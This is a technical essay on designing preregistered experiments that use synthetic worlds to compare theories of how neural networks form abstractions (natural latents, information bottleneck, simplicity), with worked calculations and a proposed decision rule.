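A registration for an experiment on abstraction needs at least the following:

- The code that generates the worlds, with all the planted latents, the division into parts, and the quantities that will vary. It should also give the values to test, or the rule for drawing them.
- The network's architecture, the training data, the number of training steps and the number of seeds. A rule should say when a run counts as failed, such as a prediction error more than 0.01 bits per word above the lowest possible. Otherwise a theorist can blame any bad result on poor training.
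- The exact version of each theory and the value of each free parameter, such as the description language and margin, the tolerance and the definition of redundancy, or the noise level and the price of information. For each value, the registration should explain which of the five methods produced it.
- All the earlier runs that influenced these choices, including the unsuccessful ones.
- The measurement, with its layer, its training budget, and its baselines on untrained networks and control tasks.
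- A rule that converts the theory's quantity into the measured one. A theory of natural latents gives errors in bits, whereas a swap between two runs gives a percentage of successes. Without a rule, a theorist can decide afterwards that 60% counts as "using" the topic.
- A numerical prediction from each theory for each world, with a margin of error, and a note of the worlds for which the theory makes no prediction.
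- The scoring rule, including how to combine results from different worlds and what to conclude if every theory fails.
- A statement from a supporter of each theory of which results would count against it, and whether they would count against the theory itself or only against the chosen parameter value.

The number of seeds needed depends on how close the rival predictions are. Suppose one theory predicts a score of 0.65 and another 0.75, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single run can't tell them apart. The average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.03, so the predictions are about three standard errors apart, which is usually enough.

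Some departures from the plan are unavoidable. Bennett and colleagues merged two groups of journals because one turned out to be too small, but they also published the original analysis. A researcher with a synthetic world can nearly always publish both analyses too. If the registration includes the scoring program, anyone can run it on the raw results and see what the conclusion would have been without the change.

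## Worlds that vary by degrees and the curves they yield

A theory with a free parameter can usually match the result from any single world, so a registered prediction is a stronger test when it covers many worlds. A *world family* is a set of synthetic worlds that differ only in one or a few adjustable quantities, called *dials*. In the toy world, the dial could be the share of stray words. The experimenter could set it at ten values between 0% and 25%, train several networks at each, and measure how strongly they use the topic. Plotting the measurement against the dial gives a *dose-response curve*, a term from pharmacology, where the dial is the dose of a drug and the measurement is its effect.

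### What a curve can test

If a theory predicts a number at each dial value, one result is enough to calibrate one free parameter. With ten dial values, a theory with one free parameter would have nine results left as tests, and a theory with three would have seven.

This count is a little high, because predicting a point between two close neighbours is mostly interpolation, as it was for the held-back results in the study of in-context learning. The remaining results test the theories better if the dial values are far apart and the rival theories disagree about what happens between them.

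A more serious objection is that some parameters just slide the curve sideways. In the target *C* + 0.1*F* + noise, *C* and *F* are fair bits. Suppose the theory says that the noise is proportional to the dial but doesn't specify the constant. Doubling the constant makes every feature of the curve appear at half the dial value, so we can choose the constant to match whatever dial value makes a network drop *C*.

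But the constant can't change the shape of the curve. The information about *C* falls from 0.9 bits to 0.1 bits as the noise grows about fivefold, wherever the fall begins. Whatever the constant, the network should also lose *F* before *C*, at a tenth of the dial value, because *F* is a tenth of the size of *C*. If a network lost *F* at 0.1 and *C* at 0.4, the theory would be wrong for every value of the constant.

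Some parameters stretch the curve as well as shift it. For example, an exponent on the dial could change the predicted ratio from 10 to 4. The experimenter then needs a third feature of a different size, which gives a second ratio to predict once the first has been used to fix the exponent.

### Choosing the dial values

Evenly spaced dial values waste runs where the theories make similar predictions. Suppose one theory predicts that a network's use of a latent falls with the dial *x* as e^(−*x*), and a rival predicts 1/(1 + *bx*). If *b* is fixed at 1, the curves are furthest apart near *x* = 2.5, where the predictions are 0.08 and 0.29, so most of the runs should go there. If *b* is free, concentrating runs there is a bad choice, because the rival also predicts 0.08 when *b* is 4.5.

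The statisticians Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a rule for this problem in 1975. The experimenter assumes that one theory is true, fits the rival's parameters to the results the first theory predicts, and chooses the dial values at which even this best fit is worst. With two dial values and equal numbers of runs at each, the rule gives roughly *x* = 0.3 and *x* = 3 here. The rival fits best with *b* = 1.7, and its predictions then differ from the first theory's by 0.07 at the lower value and 0.12 at the higher one. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, these differences are about three and five standard errors with 20 runs at each value.

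To choose the dial values, the researcher has to assume which theory is true and what its parameter values are. If the rival is true instead, other dial values may be better. Adaptive design reduces this problem by choosing the dial values in stages. The researcher trains a few networks across the whole range, refits both theories, trains the next batch at the dial values where the refitted curves differ most, and repeats.

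To find a sharp threshold, it may be enough to repeatedly test the midpoint of the interval that must contain it. Without noise, eight such runs narrow a 25-percentage-point range to about a tenth of a point, whereas eight evenly spaced runs narrow it to almost three points. A researcher can register this kind of adaptive design in advance, as long as the registration includes the rules for choosing the next value and for stopping.

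### Changing one thing at a time

Varying one property of a world often changes others that the experimenter wanted to hold fixed. Raising the share of stray words in the toy world makes the text less predictable, although each of the four words still makes up a quarter of it. With 10% stray words, the entropy of a word given the topic rises from 1 bit to 1.47 bits. If networks then use the topic less, the reason might be that single words reveal less about the topic, or that noisier text is harder to learn from.

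The experimenter could bring the entropy back to 1 bit by choosing between a topic's two words unevenly, about 88 to 12. But this correction would change the word frequencies, making "cat" much more common than "dog".

A control family is often easier to build. Its topic stays perfectly reliable, but an unrelated symbol follows each word. The symbol is 1 as often as stray words appear in the main family, and otherwise 0. At 10%, it adds the same 0.47 bits of unpredictability. If use of the topic declines in the main family but not in the control, unpredictability alone is not the cause.

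### How much data a hierarchy takes

The random hierarchy model is probably the best-studied world family of this kind. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues built it in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) to find out how much data a network needs to learn nested structure. Each example starts from a class label. A rule replaces the label with a short string of features picked at random from *m* equivalent strings. Further rules replace each feature with a string of lower-level features, again with *m* options, and this continues for *L* levels. The *m* strings that can replace the same feature are synonyms, and no string can stand for two different features. The network receives only the bottom level and has to predict the class.

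The dials are the number of classes *n*, the number of synonyms *m*, the number of levels *L* and the size of the vocabulary *v*. For deep networks, the number of training examples needed to bring the error below a tenth of the error from guessing was about

*P* = *n* × *m*^*L*.

With eight classes, eight synonyms and three levels, this is 4,096 examples. If each string contains two features and the vocabulary has eight, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to that total.

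In some series, the number of classes, the number of synonyms and the vocabulary all grew together, so those series can't show which of the three matters. Other series varied the number of synonyms or classes separately. Cagnetta and colleagues also measured how sensitive a network's second layer was to replacing strings with synonyms. This sensitivity faded at the same amount of data, and the curves from different worlds lined up once they divided the amount of data by *n* × *m*^*L*.

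The explanation compares differences in frequency with sampling noise. Synonyms occur equally often with any given class, while the frequencies of other strings usually differ by a relative amount of about √(*mv*/*m*^*L*). With *P* training examples, the sampling error in these frequencies is about √(*nmv*/*P*), which equals that difference when *P* = *n* × *m*^*L*. The vocabulary size *v* cancels, which explains why it made no difference in the experiments.

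The paper presents the measured law before the derivation, so the formula explained a curve that was already known. Still, the formula has no adjustable exponents, and *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) gives the constant in front as roughly one for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position. A separate test also supported the explanation. When Cagnetta and colleagues built worlds without the correlations between strings and classes, deep networks' accuracy stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible examples.

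However, the law depends on the learner as well as the world. It failed for deep networks trained in the "lazy" regime, where the internal features hardly change, and a clustering method can find the synonyms with fewer examples.

#### Two architectures, two slopes

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, derived separate curves for two architectures. The task was now to predict the last symbol of a string from the others. A network needs more data to discover hidden features that cover longer stretches. Because a convolutional network reuses its weights, it can apply what it learns at one position everywhere, and so get at stronger correlations. With *m* = 4, *v* = 16 and two symbols per string, the formulas give these scales for the amount of data:

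| Depth of hidden structure | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,365 | 1,365 |
| 2 | 21,845 | 5,461 |
| 3 | 349,525 | 21,845 |

Although the absolute numbers are rough, the theory gives definite ratios. Each further level should take a transformer 16 times as much data and a convolutional network four times as much. The theory also predicts how quickly the excess loss (the gap between a network's prediction error and the lowest possible error) shrinks. In this world, ten times as much data should reduce it by a factor of about 3.2 in a transformer and 10 in a convolutional network. The measured slopes agreed with the predictions, including in worlds with other values of *m* and *v*.

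The experiment also includes a real example of a curve shifting sideways. Transformers trained with the Adam optimiser learned faster than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, but rescaling the number of training steps by a constant made the two curves overlap. Someone who compared the losses at only one point in training might have mistaken the optimiser's effect for a difference in what the networks could learn.

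The mathematics allows both slopes, and matching them to architectures depends on the argument about reusing weights. To test that argument, Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks with the same local connections as the convolutional ones but separate weights at each position. These networks followed the convolutional curve at first and then took on the transformer's slope, as expected if weight sharing causes the difference.

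#### A proof, and an extension to real text

For several years, only experiments and heuristic arguments supported the law for the original task. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) then proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time can learn such a hierarchy from roughly *m*^*L* examples. The proof does not rule out learning from fewer examples.

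In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to real text, varying the amount of training data. They measured two exponents of the text. The exponent β describes how fast the correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) fades with distance, and γ describes how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. More data lets a network detect correlations over longer distances, so the excess loss should fall as the amount of data to the power −γ/(2β).

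The predicted exponent was 0.185 ± 0.013 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for Wikipedia articles. Exponents estimated from the learning curves agreed with these predictions within their 95% intervals over most of the range for the stories and the whole range for Wikipedia.

Cagnetta and colleagues did not tune these predictions to the learning curves, but they still had to make some choices. Correlations in the Wikipedia text fade in two stages, and they used the first, which covers distances up to about 32 tokens, because their datasets were too small for the networks to exploit correlations over longer distances. They also had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, since long contexts are too varied to count. Several architectures gave consistent values, so γ seems to be a property of the text.

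### The geometry of beliefs

A theory can also predict the shape of a network's internal activity. Suppose the topic in the toy world could change from one word to the next. The toy world would then be a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols. A learner can't see the current state, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each state. These probabilities are its *belief state*, and they are enough to predict the whole future of the process.

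With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. For some processes, the points a learner can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) calculated this pattern from the process and then looked for it in a trained transformer. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activity to the triangle reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed.

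Another of their processes emits two random bits and then their XOR. Different belief states in this process can give the same odds for the next symbol. A network trained to predict only the next symbol kept these states distinct, although it might have been expected to merge them. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances within the network, compared with 31% for distances between next-symbol odds. This suggests that the right target for theories of sufficient information is the whole future, not just the next symbol.

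But the theory didn't say which layer should hold the beliefs. For the xor process, Shai and colleagues found the geometry only after combining the activity of all the layers. They could explain why the last layer might lose it, but the freedom to choose a layer made the test easier to pass.

These detailed predictions each covered a single world, and later studies extended them to families of worlds. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, ten from each of four families. Linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. The theory also predicts how much more accurately a probe should recover the belief state than the next-symbol probabilities alone would allow, and the measured surplus tracked the predicted one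 across the 40 processes. In one family, the belief state and the next-symbol probabilities contain the same information in linear form, so the predicted surplus was zero, as was the measured one.

Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could predict nearly optimally. The study is therefore better evidence of what a model stores when it predicts well than of how often models predict well. The smallest model sometimes did no better than a predictor with a memory of only one symbol. Probes trained on one process also decoded beliefs about related processes better than the theory implied, so some of what they decoded was common to the family of processes.

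#### Ten dimensions or 242

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested two rival predictions that have no parameters to fit. Five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state, ran in parallel, and each visible symbol encoded one output from every process. A network could track all the combinations together, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. Both methods work equally well if the processes are independent.

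Some dimensions hold little of the variation, so the comparison counted only the dimensions needed to explain 95% of it. The joint version needed 135, the separate version 10, and the trained network 11. A network with 480 dimensions, enough for all 242, gave similar results. Recurrent networks were also closer to the separate version than to the joint one, though some of the wider ones matched it less closely.

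Shai and colleagues then added adjustable noise, replacing the true symbol with a random one with probability ε. The observer doesn't know whether a given symbol is genuine, so tracking the five processes separately now loses information. At every value of ε, the network's activity shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It later expanded, and did so more when ε was large.

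The theory had predicted a preference for separate tracking even where this makes predictions less accurate. It gave no formula for the final number of dimensions at each ε or for when the expansion would occur, so there was no numerical prediction to compare with the measured dose-response curve.

The early collapse may also have a simpler explanation. Training tends to pick up the strongest regularities first, and the ten separate dimensions may contain most of the predictable information. Researchers could check this by calculating what share of the possible improvement in loss comes from those ten dimensions at each ε. The dial also makes the data noisier overall, so a control family could corrupt each of the five hidden outputs independently, which would add noise without tying the processes together.

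The approach also extends to processes that influence each other. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that the beliefs about two interacting agents can stay separate as new observations arrive if they start out uncorrelated. It also finds separate representations of these beliefs in trained transformers.

### Sharp transitions

Some theories predict a sudden jump in the curve. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions. They mainly varied sparsity, the share of inputs in which a feature is absent. In superposition, features share dimensions, which causes some interference between them.

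The smallest case has two features and one dimension. When a feature is present, its value is anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The network can give the whole dimension to the more important feature, or store the two in opposite directions, which causes errors only when both are present and partly cancel. Let *p* be the share of inputs in which each feature is present, and *I* the importance of the lesser feature relative to the other. If the network ignores the lesser feature, the best it can do is guess its average, which costs *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4). Storing both, with weights of exactly 1 and −1 and no other adjustment, costs *p*²(1 + *I*)/6. The two costs are equal at

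*p* = 4*I* / (2 + 5*I*).

Sharing is therefore better below *p* = 57% if the features are equally important, and below 16% if one is a tenth as important as the other. The best solution changes abruptly at these points, even though *p* varies smoothly. Elhage and colleagues calculated which solution is best for different combinations of sparsity and importance, and found that trained networks switched abruptly too.

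In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per feature stayed close to 1 and then to 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity. Nobody had predicted this pattern. Elhage and colleagues explained the plateau at 1/2 afterwards, as pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. Individual features also clustered at other fractions, such as 2/3 for features arranged in triangles and 2/5 for those in pentagons. Elhage and colleagues warned that this neat geometry may partly be a peculiarity of the toy model.

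Averaging scores over seeds can hide a jump. Suppose every network switches abruptly from using a latent to ignoring it, but the threshold varies between networks from 8% to 12% stray words. The average score then falls smoothly as stray words increase, and at 10% it may be 0.5 even though each network scores either 0 or 1. A theory that predicts gradual decline in each network would wrongly appear correct. Plotting every run separately and comparing both the predicted average and the predicted spread with the observed scores would expose the error.

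### When training hides the answer

A theory that correctly describes the best solution may still appear to fail if training doesn't find that solution. For a small case with five features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. This rule is fair if the researcher chooses it beforehand, because it selects runs by how well they solve the task, not how well they agree with the theory.

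Stopping too early can also be misleading. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives exact solutions for how a concept's direction develops in a simple linear network. The paper uses "abstraction" in a narrower sense than theories of natural latents do. A network's concept of shape is abstract if the direction from circles to squares is the same for red objects as for blue ones. The paper measures this by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so a score of 1 means they are parallel.

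In a network with one hidden layer, the final score is

(1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out)).

Here ν_in is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and ν_out is the same ratio for the targets. With ν_in = 0.25 and ν_out = 0.04, the final score is 0.82. A similar formula for deeper networks gives 0.89 with four hidden layers and 0.91 with eight, so one can adjust the score by changing the depth.

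If the initial weights are very small, the score rises almost to 1, stays there for a long time, and then falls to its final value of 0.82. The smaller the initial weights, the longer this plateau lasts. A researcher who stops training during the plateau would measure a score near 1 and might reject a correct formula.

Yang and colleagues had already seen scores rise and then fall in practice and wanted their theory to account for it, so this pattern was not a new prediction. They tested other consequences on small image networks, with 20 seeds. The highest score was lower with larger initial weights, and the final score was higher in deeper networks, both as the theory predicts. These networks broke several of the theory's assumptions, and the results matched only the direction of the predicted effects. The exact linear formula also fails for ReLU networks, where the inputs matter more and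 the targets less.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), a study of synthetic geography, includes a plainer failure of training. Park trained transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, which the networks knew only by code numbers. The seven tasks included giving the distance between two cities and saying whether two line segments cross. The study varied the number of tasks each network learned from one to three. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks should agree more as they learn more tasks, because fewer representations are good enough for all of them.

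Agreement rose, even between networks that had no task in common. Measured by CKA, it levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers with two or three tasks. The hypothesis had predicted that agreement would rise, but not by how much or that it would level off, and with only three dial values, many different curves would fit. Representations also varied considerably between seeds for the same task, and most comparisons used just three seeds.

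Networks could not learn the crossing task alone, but when Park paired it with any other task, they learned both. The networks trained only on crossing had almost nothing in common with the others because they had not learned their task, so this difference is not strong evidence against convergence. Park left crossing out of the averages. Including it would have lowered the single-task average and made the measured effect of adding tasks larger.

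Park also tested a rule with no free parameters. The rule was that training on two tasks should improve performance on any task as much as the better of the two does alone. After teaching a network all seven tasks, Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the network on questions about them from two tasks at a time. Pairs that included the distance task consistently did worse than the rule predicted. With these pairs, the network's errors in placing the new cities were also almost ten times as large as with the other pairs. When the invented cities were in the data from the start, the network placed them as well as any others, so their location was not the problem.

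In a synthetic world, the experimenter knows the lowest possible loss and can see whether a network has come close to it. If it hasn't, the experimenter can test whether training or the theory failed by setting the weights to the solution the theory predicts and continuing training. If the weights stay there and the loss is lower than that of networks trained from random weights, then training had missed a better solution. If the weights move away and the loss falls further, the theory was wrong about which solution is best. A theory about which summaries learners come to use also has to explain the missed solution, because a network that never finds the planted latent doesn't use it.

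## A worked comparison of three theories

Nobody has yet run the experiment described here. It would compare a theory of natural latents, the information bottleneck and a simplicity theory in a world small enough that a pocket calculator is enough to compute every prediction.

Each example from the world is a pair of views, *X* and *Y*, like two photographs of the same room. In the basic version, each view consists of three numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1. The first numbers of the two views have a correlation of 0.9, the second numbers 0.6 and the third numbers 0.3. Everything else is independent. These are the same three modes as in the earlier waterline example, with 1.198, 0.322 and 0.068 bits of mutual information, or 1.588 in total. The experimenter rotates each view at random before the learner sees it, so every number the learner receives is a mixture of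 the three modes. The experimenter then undoes the rotation for the analysis.

### Why counting modes fails

Testing which modes a learner drops first can't distinguish the theories, because the natural latent and the bottleneck's summary both lose the weakest mode first and the strongest last.

The two theories even match in how much dependence is unexplained when each mode drops out. Galstyan and colleagues show that every mode in the bottleneck's summary leaves the same amount of information about the target unexplained, ½ log₂[1/(1 − 1/β)]. The third mode drops out at 1/β = 0.3² = 0.09, where the formula gives 0.068 bits for each of the first two modes. The third mode's own 0.068 bits are also unexplained, so the total is 0.204 bits, which is also where the third mode drops out of the natural latent.

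Counting modes doesn't even distinguish between versions of the bottleneck. *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2023) replaced mutual information with two other measures of dependence. This generally changed the summaries, but the modes entered at the same values of the trade-off parameter.

### How many bits each mode gets

The theories disagree about how much a learner stores about the modes it keeps. Let *r* be the correlation that remains in those modes once someone knows the natural latent. By the formula of Sula and Gastpar, the natural latent carries

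½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] − ½ log₂[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

bits about a mode. The first term is ½ log₂ 19 = 2.124 for the first mode and ½ log₂ 4 = 1 for the second. When the third mode drops out, *r* is 0.3 and the second term is ½ log₂(1.3/0.7) = 0.447. The natural latent then carries 1.68 bits about the first mode and 0.55 about the second, a ratio of 3.0.

The bottleneck stores ½ log₂[(β − 1)ρ²/(1 − ρ²)] bits about a mode. The third mode drops out at β = 1/0.09 = 11.11, so β − 1 is 10.11. The fraction ρ²/(1 − ρ²) is 0.81/0.19 = 4.263 for the first mode and 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625 for the second. Multiplying these by 10.11 gives 43.1 and 5.69. Taking half the base-2 logarithm of each gives 2.71 bits for the first mode and 1.25 bits for the second, a ratio of 2.2.

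No tolerance or price appears in these results, because the third mode's disappearance fixes both. But the researcher does have to say which information counts:

| Summary and mode | Bits about both views | Bits about *X* | Bits about *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latent, first mode | 1.68 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Natural latent, second mode | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bottleneck, first mode | 2.71 | 2.71 | 1.13 |
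| Bottleneck, second mode | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who measured only the information about *X* would find a ratio of 3.5 for a perfect natural latent, and might reject the theory because the ratio was not 3.0. The registration should therefore specify information about both views together.

In the table, both summaries explain the same 1.384 bits of dependence, but the natural latent does so with 2.23 bits and the bottleneck needs 3.97. The bottleneck needs more because it builds its summary from *X* alone, so it has to include some of the noise peculiar to *X*. The natural latent can draw on both views and average some of that noise away.

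The ratio is risky to measure because it changes with the tolerance. A natural latent that explains all the dependence carries 2.12 bits about the first mode and 1.00 about the second, a ratio of 2.1. The bottleneck has almost the same ratio at the point where the third mode drops out, so a researcher who measured at the wrong point could credit the wrong theory.

Differences in bits between modes are safer predictions. While the natural latent keeps all three modes, the term with *r* is the same for each, so it cancels when we subtract one mode's bits from another's. The first mode always has 1.68 bits more than the third, and the second always has 0.55 bits more than the third. For the bottleneck, β − 1 cancels in the same way, and the corresponding differences are always 2.71 and 1.25 bits. The researcher can therefore test these predictions on any network that keeps all three modes, without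 finding the exact point where the third disappears.

### When a mode is worth describing

The simplicity theory predicts how many examples a learner needs before it uses a mode. Knowing about a mode saves its mutual information, *I*, on every example. Describing the mode costs ½ log₂ *n* bits for the value of its correlation, by the usual convention for *n* examples, plus *c* bits for everything else. The description language determines *c*. The learner keeps the mode if

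*nI* > ½ log₂ *n* + *c*.

Suppose *c* is 20. With 71 examples, the second mode saves 22.86 bits and costs 23.07, so the learner leaves it out. With 72 it saves 23.18 and costs 23.08, so it enters. For the third mode, 356 examples save 24.22 bits at a cost of 24.24, and 357 save 24.29 at the same cost to two decimals. Other languages give very different thresholds:

| *c* | Second mode enters at | Third mode enters at |
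|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | the first example | 39 examples |
| 20 bits | 72 examples | 357 examples |
| 100 bits | 324 examples | 1,548 examples |

Without a fixed value of *c*, the theory could fit a third mode that appears at 39 examples or at 1,548. Calibration removes most of this freedom. If the second mode appears between 66 and 79 examples, *c* must be between 18.2 and 22.3 bits, and the third mode must appear between 330 and 391 examples.

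The simplicity theory doesn't predict how many bits a learner stores about a mode, and the other two theories don't predict how many examples it takes for a mode to enter. The simplicity theory could therefore be right along with either of the others, so the experiment consists of two tests on the same networks.

### A learner that favours neither theory

The learner has to see both views for the natural latent and the bottleneck summary to differ. *Extended Gray-Wyner System with Complementary Causal Side Information* (2017) formulates the bottleneck as a search over latents that depend on only one view. If the learner sees only *X*, the natural latent is restricted in the same way. The dependence it leaves unexplained is then I(*X*;*Y*) minus the information the latent reveals about *Y*, so the best natural latent is also the best bottleneck summary.

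The training loss must not contain either theory. A standard variational autoencoder meets this condition. Its encoder turns each pair of views into a code, which is a short list of noisy numbers, and its decoder predicts the two views separately from the code. The loss is a penalty for prediction errors plus the number of bits in the code. Karakasis and Saad describe Bach and Jordan's statistical model behind this design, in which each view is a linear function of a shared latent variable plus its own noise.

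To see why this loss is neutral, write h for the uncertainty in a continuous variable and *Z* for the code. With the best possible decoder:

- Predicting the views separately costs h(*X* | *Z*) + h(*Y* | *Z*), which equals h(*X*,*Y* | *Z*) + I(*X*;*Y* | *Z*).
- The code costs I(*X*,*Y*;*Z*), which equals h(*X*,*Y*) − h(*X*,*Y* | *Z*).

The sum is h(*X*,*Y*) + I(*X*;*Y* | *Z*). The first term depends only on the world, so the network can reduce only the second, the dependence that the code leaves unexplained. When the third mode drops out, the second term is 0.204 bits for both theories' summaries. The bottleneck's code is longer, but it reduces the bits needed for the prediction errors by the same amount. Both codes therefore give the same loss, so if networks consistently end up with one of them, that tendency comes from training. A theory about which summaries learners come to use should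 predict it.

This neutrality is easy to destroy by accident. *Learning with Succinct Common Representation Based on Wyner's Common Information* (2019) trains a similar network with an added penalty on information in the shared code. The penalty makes sense for learning a compact code, but here it would guarantee that the natural latent wins, because the natural latent explains the same dependence with fewer bits.

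Networks with such a penalty are still useful for checking the measurement. With an extra penalty of 0.3 per bit, the best code for a network that receives both views is the natural latent at *r* = 0.3, with 1.68 and 0.55 bits. If the encoder receives only *X* and the extra penalty is 0.09, the best code is the bottleneck's, with 2.71 and 1.25 bits. If the measurement doesn't recover these numbers from networks built to produce them, it can't be trusted on other networks.

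### The registration

The registration would fix the following:

- **World.** The three correlations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The world comes in two sizes. In the small one each view has only its three shared numbers, and in the large one each view also has 17 numbers of private noise.
- **Network.** The encoder and decoder are linear, the code has six units, and there is no penalty on large weights, since that could break the tie between the codes. Training stops at the lowest loss on 10,000 separate pairs. A run counts as failed only if that loss is still falling after 200,000 steps.
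- **Dial.** The number of training pairs takes the values 10, 15, 22, 33, 50, 75, 110, 165, 250, 375, 560, 840, 1,250, 1,900 and 2,800. Around each mode's entry point, the researcher adds values until the two on either side of it are within 20% of each other.
- **Seeds.** There are 20 networks for each dial value and size. Ten start with similar weights on both views, and ten with weights on one view that are ten times as large. The first pass takes 600 networks.
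- **Natural latents.** The parts are the two views, and redundancy has its stochastic definition. The predicted differences from the third mode are 1.68 and 0.55 bits.
- **Bottleneck.** One view is the data and the other is the target, and the measure is ordinary mutual information. The predicted differences are 2.71 and 1.25 bits, whichever view the network treats as the data.
- **Simplicity.** The second mode's entry in the large world sets *c*. The same *c* then predicts the third mode's entry there and both entries in the small world.
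- **Controls.** Ten networks of each of the two kinds with an extra charge train on 100,000 pairs from the small world. Their average bits must be within 0.1 of the known answers, or the experiment gives no verdict.

The researcher also has to say how to measure bits per mode. The code's noise is part of the network, so the information is finite without any bins. The encoder is linear and the experimenter knows the world's correlations, so there is an exact formula:

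I(*X*ᵢ,*Y*ᵢ;*Z*) = ½ log₂[det Cov(*Z*) / det Cov(*Z* | *X*ᵢ,*Y*ᵢ)].

Here *X*ᵢ and *Y*ᵢ are the two numbers that make up mode *i*. The formula compares the overall spread of the code with the spread that remains when those two numbers are held fixed. The formula still works if the network mixes several modes in one unit. A mode counts as kept if the code explains at least half of the dependence between its two numbers. A mode's entry point is the number of pairs at which half the networks keep it.

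### The decision rule

The first test uses every network that keeps all three modes. A theory passes if both differences are within 0.25 bits of its predictions in at least 80% of the networks with even starting weights and at least 80% of those with lopsided ones. For natural latents, the windows are 1.43 to 1.93 bits for the first difference and 0.30 to 0.80 bits for the second. For the bottleneck, they are 2.46 to 2.96 bits and 1.00 to 1.50 bits. The windows don't overlap, so the two theories can't both pass. Someone with no theory, who thought the first difference was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4 bits and the second anywhere from 0 to 2, would give each pair of windows about a 3% chance of containing both differences. If fewer than 40 networks keep all three modes, the first test has no result.

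The 80% applies to individual networks, not to their average. If half the networks had the natural latent's code and half had the bottleneck's, the average differences would be about 2.2 and 0.9 bits, values that no single network would have.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Differences near 1.68 and 0.55 bits from both kinds of start | Supports natural latents and counts against the bottleneck |
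| Differences near 2.71 and 1.25 bits from both kinds of start | Supports the bottleneck and counts against natural latents |
| Differences that depend on the starting weights | Counts against both |
| Steady differences somewhere else | Counts against both |
| Modes enter where the calibrated *c* predicts, in both sizes | Supports the simplicity theory |
| The third mode enters outside the predicted range | Counts against the simplicity theory for every fixed *c* |

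Failures in the first test would count against the theories themselves, at least for this kind of network, because no free parameters are left to adjust. The simplicity theory's only free parameter, *c*, was already fitted to the second mode. Its supporters could still argue that *c* differs between modes, but they would have to specify by how much before the experiment.

### Weak points

Supporters of the bottleneck could object to the first test because their theory describes how to summarise one thing in order to predict another, and this network receives both at once. They might say that the theory makes no prediction here, in which case the 2.71 and 1.25 bits are only what a network that relies on a single view would produce. Supporters of natural latents could object too, since Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't predict which latent training will find. I think both objections are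 fair, and the only remedy is to ask supporters of each theory to sign the predictions, or decline to, before the test is run.

The simplicity theory has a different problem, because real learners would respond to the number of examples even if the theory were false. A network can't estimate a weak correlation from a few noisy pairs, and a badly estimated mode makes its predictions worse. Each parameter that a network estimates from *n* examples adds roughly 0.72/*n* bits to its loss on every new example. Describing *k* shared modes between two views of *d* numbers takes *k*(2*d* − *k*) parameters. In the large world, the second mode adds 37 parameters and the third adds 35. Including these modes starts to improve predictions at about 83 and 371 examples, close to the 72 and 357 that the simplicity theory predicts with *c* = 20. An experiment with only the large world could therefore seem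 to confirm the theory when the networks were only avoiding estimation error.

This is why the design includes a small world. There the second mode adds only three parameters and the third adds one, so estimation error alone would let both enter within a few dozen examples at most. If *c* is the penalty for naming a mode in some language, the thresholds should not change. I expect them to fall, which would refute the theory in this form. Its supporters could instead register a language that penalizes every weight, and then *c* would also shrink in the small world. But the more closely the penalties follow the number of parameters, the harder it is to distinguish the theory from ordinary statistics.

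Gaussian worlds are also unusual in having exact formulas and optimal codes that linear networks can represent. For other distributions, the formula for the information that a natural latent must carry gives only a lower bound, with a correction for how far the distribution is from Gaussian, according to *Lower bound on Wyner's Common Information* (2021). Each new component of the bottleneck's summary is then the most strongly correlated non-linear feature not yet included, according to *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020), and a linear encoder might miss it.

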